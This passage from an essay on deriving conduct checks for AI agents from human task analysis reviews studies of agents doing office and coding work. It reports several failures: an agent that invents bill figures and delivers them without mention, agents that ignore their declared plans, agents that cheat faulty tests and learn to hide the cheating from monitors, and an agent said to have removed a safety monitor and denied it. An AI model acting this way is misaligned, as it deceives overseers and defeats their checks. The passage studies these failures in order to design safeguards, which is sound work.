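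The task set is also small. It included only two design tasks, on which the 72 per cent match between people and agents was not significantly above the 50 per cent that Wang and colleagues treat as chance. The same language model labelled both sets of recordings and proposed the pairs, so the match would have been inflated if the model tended to label different work in the same words.

Although people and the agents went through similar stages, people's average success rate was 85 per cent and the agents' was 47 per cent. These agents dated from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. Better agents might be able to use a screen as people do, but they might equally write programs for even more of the work, since that is usually faster.

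People's methods are also changing. About a quarter of the human recordings involved AI tools. Workers who used AI for a single step mostly kept the usual workflow, but those who handed over the whole task spent their time reviewing and debugging, and shared only 40 per cent of their steps with people working without AI. That figure is rough, because the percentages imply only about three such recordings. Still, an analyst who observes an accounts department today may describe how clerks supervise an agent, which is a poor basis for specifying how the agent should process an invoice.

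### Two later comparisons

*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems. Its system, MAP, describes a recording at four levels that build on GOMS: input actions, what each action does on the screen, methods and goals. A language model chooses each method from a fixed list of 14, such as "edit" or "search". It doesn't see the task instructions, so it can't simply repeat what the worker was supposed to do. Its choices matched a human annotator's for about 80 per cent of actions.

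They compared 16 people, eight of whom were blind and used screen readers, with two versions of an agent on 30 computer tasks. The agents again resembled people more in their methods than in their individual actions. The same was true of blind and sighted users, who mostly used the same methods even though blind users worked entirely from the keyboard and sighted users often pointed and clicked. A specification that prescribed mouse clicks would have been wrong for half the people in the study, let alone for an agent.

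However, the agents corrected their work, asked for help and recovered from trouble less often than the people recorded. An analyst can't assume that an agent will do these things just because every clerk does. If the payment program returns no answer, a clerk may check for the first payment before trying again without being told, but the agent's specification should require this check.

Comparing only broad steps can also hide important differences between people and agents. *TraceML* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 430 histories of people's work with agents' runs in seven competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants build models to make predictions from data. When edits were sorted into broad kinds, OpenAI's coding agent Codex was about as close to the strongest people as groups of people were to each other, but finer categories clearly separated Codex from the people.

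For example, entrants often combine the predictions of several models, a technique called ensembling. Strong competitors most often did this by adding a new model. In 78 per cent of its ensembling edits, Codex only reweighted models it already had. Among people, adding or changing a model raised the chance that the next version would score better, and reweighting lowered it. Neither made a difference for Codex. Yan and colleagues point out that a checklist that recorded only whether the agent used ensembling would have ranked Codex above the best people.

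The comparison is uneven because people had weeks, while the agents had twelve hours and ran on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. But the point about checklists doesn't depend on the model's strength. The step "Compare the documents" could accomplish just as little if an agent opened both files and compared only the supplier's name.

### The invented bills

The most worrying case in Wang and colleagues' study involved a task that people found trivial. An agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet but couldn't read the bills. It made up plausible amounts, entered them and delivered the file without mentioning the problem, even in its written reasoning.

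The workflow that the researchers' software produced from such a run did not show that the agent had invented data either. One step read "create a Python script to extract data from 5 receipts just viewed", although the agent had made up five entries and exported them to Excel. Wang and colleagues found that the descriptions often restated the user's instruction, because agents rarely say when they depart from it. A check that compared the described steps with the required ones would have passed the run.

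The raw trace might not show whether an agent invented the amounts, because an agent that read five bills correctly could also type the five amounts into its script. A rule against typed-in amounts would therefore raise false alarms. A reliable check has to compare the amounts with the bills, using either a second program that can read them or a person who looks at a sample. If the agent invented every figure, checking one bill would probably reveal it. In the invoice task, the purchase order and delivery record provide some protection, because invented prices and quantities are unlikely to match both.

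Another agent in the study had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for the reports and used the copies it found. A rule about the trace would help here because both the search and the new files appear in it. The specification could require every figure to come from a supplied file unless the user approves another source.

Descriptions of steps can still help a human reviewer. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared people who reviewed an agent's run as a diagram of steps with people who reviewed it as a chat. In every task, those with the diagram were better at judging whether the run was correct. The gap was large when the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong outputs, because the diagram showed that a connection between steps was missing. A diagram is less likely to reveal a fault inside a step whose label is false.

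### Plans that agents declare and don't follow

A company could ask the agent to write a plan and have someone approve it, but this only controls the agent's conduct if the agent follows the plan. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents do so in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, using three language models on four benchmarks. Each model wrote a plan, then worked one action at a time with the plan in its instructions but nothing to enforce it. A program counted the plan as followed if the agent's actions included every declared step in order, even with extra actions in between.

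| Benchmark | Kind of task | Runs that followed the plan, range for the three models |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 42–68% |
| Mind2Web | Using websites | 28–45% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household chores | 22–27% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in software | 12–25% |

Agents followed long plans less often than short ones. On the household chores, they followed 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 5 to 21 per cent of plans with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable under such a strict test. An agent with an independent 80 per cent chance of completing each step would follow a five-step plan 33 per cent of the time and a seven-step plan 21 per cent of the time.

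The percentages are also uncertain because it is hard to judge whether an agent followed a plan. On 100 of the household runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was low (kappas of 0.31 and 0.34), but the annotators' agreement with each other was barely higher (0.35). Plans submitted for approval should probably state a visible result for each step, as Annett wanted for the goals in an HTA.

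Departing from a plan isn't necessarily misconduct, since an agent that planned to pay an invoice shouldn't pay it if it can't find the purchase order. Plan quality, as judged by a language model, was also barely correlated with success on the household chores (0.18 at most). A declared plan is therefore a poor specification and a poor record of what happened. If a manager approves a plan that includes a £6,000 payment, the monitor should still check the supplier, the amount and the account when the agent tries to pay.

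Oota and colleagues also tried using software to enforce the plan's structure. In one arrangement, a model divided the task into subgoals, and the software assigned each to a separate worker agent. With DeepSeek-V4, success rose from 48 to 84 per cent on the household chores and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repairs. This is evidence for the fourth link, insofar as "better" means completing more tasks. However, the subgoals came from the model, and the experiment didn't test whether the agents respected any limits on their conduct.

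### Using descriptions of human work to guide agents

When Wang and colleagues added human workflows to an agent's instructions for the bills task, the agent went through the bills one at a time and produced a correct spreadsheet. The same approach didn't help an agent that couldn't navigate a file system, probably because it already knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out. These are single examples, but they suggest that descriptions of human workflows are most useful when the agent lacks a method.

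In a larger test, Yan and colleagues condensed their findings about people into a prompt of about a thousand tokens and repeated it to Codex every half hour. Scores improved in five of the seven competitions and stayed about the same in the other two. Repeating a prompt without the planning advice did not help, so the prompt's content mattered. Codex also did about a fifth as much reweighting of existing models.

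One prohibition in the prompt was too strict. Codex entirely stopped judging its models on a single held-out portion of the data, as instructed, but the best people still did this in about a quarter of the versions of their work. An analyst who prohibits everything that experts usually avoid will forbid some of what experts do.

*ALLOY* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lets users teach an agent by demonstration. As someone works in a browser, ALLOY records the clicks, typing and pages visited, and language models turn them into a diagram of subtasks. The user can add, remove or reconnect subtasks before agents carry them out. Each subtask has a purpose, inputs, outputs, preconditions and instructions for handling problems. This is close to Annett's definition of an operation and could be a useful starting point for checks. But a single demonstration may not include any problems, in which case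 the model has to make up the instructions for handling them.

Twelve people tried ALLOY on three tasks: posting on social media, planning a trip and gathering news about visa rules. They were satisfied with the first result in 9 of 12 attempts using demonstrations, 7 of 12 using an ordinary prompt, and 10 of 12 when they built the diagram by hand. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The study measured users' satisfaction and how easily they could reuse a workflow, but did not compare the agents' behavior with the demonstrations.

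*Human Tool* uses hierarchical task analysis (HTA) to decide when an agent should call on a person. A subtask goes to the person if it needs a human ability, information that only the person has, or the person's authority. A manager's approval of a large payment would fall under authority. In an experiment with 32 people, travel plans scored 87 per cent for accuracy when the agent led and called on the person, against 73 per cent when the person led and used the AI as a tool. Stories also received better ratings. The experiment compared two ways of working together, so it can't show how much the HTA contributed.

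Programs graded those travel plans against fixed constraints, such as the budget and a rule against eating at the same restaurant twice. The study therefore combined a loose form of HTA with automatic checks, but the constraints came from an existing benchmark, and the HTA was not based on observations of people planning trips. Figueiredo's CWA was based on observation, but her tests concerned dialogue quality. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues used levels based on GOMS to compare behaviour, without judging whether it was acceptable.

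No published study appears to have derived conduct checks from an HTA, a GOMS model or a CWA of human work and tested them on AI agents. The nearest precedent is still CATS, which tracked airline pilots.

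## Open-ended work: what can be specified and what needs judgement

Much office and software work lacks the explicit goals, few controls and visible results that let CATS follow airline pilots. Work is open-ended to the extent that it has three features, all of which an observer can look for:

- **People settle the goal during the work.** Whoever asked for it changes or adds to the request after seeing a draft or hearing what the worker has found.
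- **Nobody can list the possible actions.** New recordings of the work keep showing kinds of action that earlier recordings didn't.
- **People judge the quality.** Someone has to read the result to decide whether it is good, and two qualified readers can disagree without either having the facts wrong.

Most jobs have these features to some degree. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "work openness" for how far an agent has to discover the relevant information, objects and rules for itself, and "work persistence" for whether the agent remains responsible after it delivers a result. Paying a company's invoices for a year is persistent but not very open, while a single request to find out why bookings have fallen is open but not very persistent.

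### A bad repair that passes every check

An agent repairing the failing date test can obey every limit derived from the cognitive work analysis and still do bad work. The faulty code divides the 71 hours of a three-night stay in March by 24 and rounds down to two. If the agent makes the code round up instead, the test passes. The agent has kept all the tests, left the server's settings alone and exposed no passwords, and a hurried colleague approves the change. But a stay from 24 to 27 October, when the clocks go back, lasts 73 hours, so the website charges a customer for four nights instead of three.

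A program that compared the function with a calendar for thousands of random stays would catch this mistake. But the agent could also write a correct new function for the booking page and leave the old one in the page that calculates refunds. The program would miss that if it tested only the new function.

Each feature of open-ended work undermines a different part of a task analysis:

| Feature | Part of the analysis | What happens in the repair |
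|---|---|---|
| People settle the goal during the work | The top goal | The cancellation page uses the same function to decide whether a customer gave 48 hours' notice, so somebody has to decide where the site should count dates and where it should count hours |
| Nobody can list the actions | The operations | "Edit the code" covers everything the agent might write but doesn't distinguish good edits from bad ones |
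| People judge the quality | The completion test | "The failing test passes" is true of rounding up and of counting dates |

The programmer who asked for the repair had not thought about the cancellation page, so even a careful interview beforehand would not have revealed that decision. Dividing "edit the code" into smaller operations doesn't help much either, because the next fault will need different operations.

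### Criteria written by experts

When quality can't be computed, researchers ask people who do the job to judge it. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks across 44 occupations. Each task has a request, often with files attached, and a finished piece of work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared the human's work with an AI model's without being told which was which. They ranked whole pieces of work instead of applying written criteria, and each comparison took over an hour.

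The expert graders agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time, but they would have agreed half the time by picking winners at random. An automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, and less often when it judged work by capable models from OpenAI, which also built the grader. In 2025, the best model won or tied in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. Models have since improved so much that this figure is mainly of historical interest.

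GDPval also avoids much of the difficulty of deciding what the goal is. Graders considered 89 per cent of the requests well specified, and Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge or on communication between people. When they cut the requests to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. A high score therefore shows that a model can do well-described professional work, but a clerk's manager may describe the work less clearly than GDPval does.

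Several benchmarks from 2026 use written criteria, often called rubrics. For *FinEvo-Bench* (2026), which covers financial work, one expert drafted a 100-point rubric for each group of six tasks, and a second tried it on all six to look for omissions. Answers can differ in structure and wording, but they are penalised for invented data and decisions beyond the agent's role. Preparing 20 groups of tasks, including files and reference answers, took about 1,200 person-hours, or 60 per group.

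*OfficeTown* (2026) describes a larger effort, in which 71 experts from eight professional domains helped build and review tasks. The records cover 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria, or about 31 per task. Reviewers looked for missing criteria and for valid solutions that the criteria would wrongly reject. They also marked which failures make the work unusable. An analyst could review rules about an agent's conduct in the same way, since missing rules let violations through and rules that reject acceptable conduct cause false alarms.

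Experts can agree quite closely when they judge one aspect of a piece of work at a time. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), three experts audited 460 judgements about financial models that agents had built in spreadsheets. The experts agreed in 89.4 per cent of cases, and an AI judge matched their consensus in 86.7 per cent. The judge matched it most often on nearly mechanical matters (91.2 per cent) and less often on a model's assumptions (85.0 per cent) and valuation (82.9 per cent). These figures aren't directly comparable with GDPval's, because the graders did different things, but they suggest that breaking quality into parts makes some of it easier to judge, while the parts that depend most on professional judgement remain the hardest.

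*FinProBench* (2026) derived criteria from professionals' finished work and used them to grade people and agents on 20 financial tasks. The human work scored 73.7 on average, and three agents, Codex, Qoder and Claude Code, scored between 69.6 and 70.3. The confidence intervals overlap, so the test does not clearly separate the agents from the professionals. The professionals lost about a quarter of the points, perhaps because their work had real faults or because the criteria demanded things that good work can leave out.

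AI judges applied those criteria and agreed with one another on 89.5 per cent of judgements. This shows that the criteria are fairly clear, but it doesn't show that they are right. *SoK* (2026), a review of how researchers grade legal answers, found that several benchmarks report how often judges agree with one another but not how often they agree with people. Others publish no agreement figures, and one validated its criteria on only three scripts, all of which had passed.

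Language models can draft criteria, but they don't reliably reproduce what experts ask for. On three financial benchmarks, the system in *FinAutoRubric* (2026) matched 81, 61 and 41 per cent of the experts' criteria, including the expected values. The lowest figure came from a benchmark whose experts had listed many facts that went beyond the question. Some of these may be facts any good financial analyst would include, and others may be one expert's habits. A task analyst who finds such a criterion has to ask other experts about it, as with a step that only one surgeon mentions.

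### When a check becomes a reward

A rubric or an automatic test can also serve as a reward in training. Elkoussy and Perez got good results this way with rules that covered the whole task, but checks on open-ended work have gaps. If developers reward a model whenever its repair passes the tests, rounding up gets the same reward as counting dates. If rounding up is also easier for the model to find, it will appear in more of the rewarded runs, and training will make it more common.

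Developers should keep some checks out of the reward, because penalising agents for cheating can teach them to hide it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, summarises a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which a second model read an agent's reasoning and could detect cheating in coding tasks. Once the second model's output became part of the reward, agents under strong training pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid the intention. Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which agents learned concealment from penalties on their final actions alone, and carried the hidden cheating over to new tasks. The team behind the booking website could train on its ordinary tests and use the comparison with a calendar only to find out what the model had learned.

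Vaid's own experiments involved no training. He gave 20,111 agents, running on six frontier models, programming problems that each included a faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the test. In some experiments, agents worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled "accepted" or "rejected". These are some of the results:

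| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, with an empty record | 33% |
| Record contains only honest work | 4% |
| Record contains an accepted cheat | 94% |
| Record contains a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. But Vaid also varied single details. When he told agents working alone that passing code is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed that sentence from the instructions for team agents with an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated. Agents may have read the acceptance as permission. A teammate's cheat also showed them a method that worked, which would explain why some agents copied rejected cheats.

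Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each able to see the code of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated. In smaller experiments, however, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem within the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record.

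Early warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 when one honest agent pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, and to 2 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in real teams. They still matter for the booking website, because an agent that searches the repository's history will find old changes that reviewers accepted, possibly including a workaround like rounding up. Blocking new workarounds may not be enough if the agent can copy an old one. The team should remove known workarounds or label them clearly as mistakes, although a label alone may not stop copying.

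### Narrowing the task

One response to incomplete checks is to delegate less. Arora and colleagues want a team to justify using an agent before building it. Reasons in favour include steps that nobody can set out in advance and information that fixed rules handle badly. The team must also be able to evaluate progress, limit the harm, and measure an advantage over a simpler arrangement. For an agent that coordinates patients' discharge from hospital, they suggest a reduction of at least 20 per cent in delays and medication errors over 90 patient episodes. They rule out using an agent if nobody can verify the outcome.

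The team then writes down when the agent must stop or hand over. The hospital agent stops if data is missing from a patient's chart for two hours, and a clinician resolves any conflict between the agents that handle medication and insurance. A new version of the underlying model must pass the tests of these limits again, as well as tests of accuracy.

A narrower version of the date repair might look like this:

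- **Boundary.** Change only the function that counts nights, so that it counts calendar dates.
- **Evidence.** Submit the results for stays across both clock changes, a list of every page that uses the function, and an explanation of the fault.
- **Escalation.** Return the task to a programmer if any of those pages needs hours, or after three failed attempts.

Rounding up would now fail, and the agent would have to mention the cancellation page. But a programmer could write this specification only after working out what was wrong. When nobody understands the fault, the team could first ask the agent to diagnose it, without letting it submit changes, and then use its report to write the narrower task. A programmer would still have to judge whether the diagnosis is right, but before the agent changed anything.

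The best evidence for this approach comes from the experiments on blocking, in which programs could enforce about three quarters of the requirements without lowering task success. But the agents in those experiments already had narrow jobs. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners about their proposal but have not yet tested it on working systems.

Escalation is especially hard to specify, because an agent that doesn't recognise a problem won't ask for help. Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, propose calculating when an agent should hand over. Their index rises as the agent repeats its prompts, as the person takes longer to respond or refuses more often, and as an estimate of the person's trust falls:

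index = min(1, persistence × sensitivity / trust)

In one example, an agent reminds an elderly person to take medicine. The index rises from 0.27 after two unanswered prompts to 0.56 after five. At 0.6 the agent must reconsider its approach, and at a higher threshold a human carer takes over.

In a general simulation, this nearly eliminated failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. But simulations depend on their designers' assumptions, and the results were less encouraging when Almohammadi and colleagues applied the index to recorded runs, covering 208 harmful requests that seven language models had received. It improved refusals only for the two models that already refused most of the requests, in one case from 84.1 to 90.9 per cent. The index also measures how a person reacts to the agent, so it wouldn't rise if an agent rounded up the number of nights without saying so. For software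 repairs, specific triggers such as "another page uses this function" look more useful.

### Teaching principles

The other response is to teach the agent what people care about and rely on its judgement when its instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI moved further in this direction on 29 October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public document describing how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The revised document has five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also retired most of the detailed style guidance so that style can adapt to what people prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec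 Around Five Core Values* (2026).

OpenAI's updated Model Spec leaves room for judgement but keeps firm safety limits and an order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice. He welcomes a longer discussion of following both the letter and the spirit of instructions, and a new note against getting round restrictions by delegating the forbidden action. But he criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which leaves the difficult cases unexplained. Anyone writing examples for an office agent could make the same mistake.

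OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives reasons for keeping rules. Some rules made up for the models' limited ability. For example, the Spec once told models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. Other rules record choices about values, which greater intelligence can't settle. OpenAI argues that ambiguity does more harm as models become more capable and act more independently.

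Task analysts could mark which instructions make up for a model's limits and which record a company's decisions, and review the first kind whenever the model changes. For example, a step that tells an agent how to compare two documents may become unnecessary with the next model. A rule that a manager must approve payments above £5,000 would still apply, because it records the company's decision about who may spend its money.

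The evidence for teaching principles comes largely from AI developers. Researchers at Anthropic report that training Claude on examples of good behaviour was often insufficient. Teaching it to explain why some actions are better than others worked better, and combining the two appeared to work best. Some of the training material that helped, such as stories about AIs behaving admirably, was very unlike the tests. This is encouraging for open-ended work, where agents meet situations their developers didn't anticipate, but the tests measured general alignment and not the quality of office work.

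Another Anthropic proposal adds a training stage in which the model reads many documents discussing its specification before it sees examples of the specified behaviour. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better* reports that specifications which explained the values behind their rules carried over to new situations better than lists of rules. Models trained on rules alone sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm, for instance by treating their own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule was meant to prevent. But concrete guidance worked better than general principles, so the study doesn't support replacing detailed rules with a few broad values.

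In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. But he tested only one Anthropic model, and he cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. So a company can't infer from a developer's published principles how a particular model will behave.

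OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec, and it has not yet published results from the new training methods it is exploring. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that a week before the revision, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Using both

Fixed limits and principles can cover different parts of the same job. Fixed limits suit actions that are hard to undo and that a program can recognise, such as sending money, exposing a password or altering the customer database. Principles suit choices within those limits, such as whether to repair one function or rewrite the module around it. A company shouldn't rely on a principle where it could remove a permission. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the revised Spec puts its guidance on controlling side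 effects among the principles that users can explicitly override, though this may change little in practice. If an agent must never change the test server's settings, it is safest to give it no way to do so.

Cognitive work analysis could help connect the rules with the principles. The Decoder reports that the training documents had to present a behaviour as a consequence of a value, and that it wasn't enough for the two to appear together. An abstraction hierarchy already records such links. An analyst could use the booking website's hierarchy to write "Keep the existing tests, because they prevent wrong bookings." A program could enforce the instruction, while the reason might steer the agent away from rounding up, which leaves every test in place but still produces wrong bookings.

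Expert criteria could then cover what the checks miss. Every month, two programmers could independently grade a random sample of repairs, including some that passed every check, on whether each one removed the cause of the problem and left other pages working. If both find the same fault, the team may be able to write a new check for it. The programmers should resolve any disagreement about what makes a good repair before asking an agent to meet that standard.
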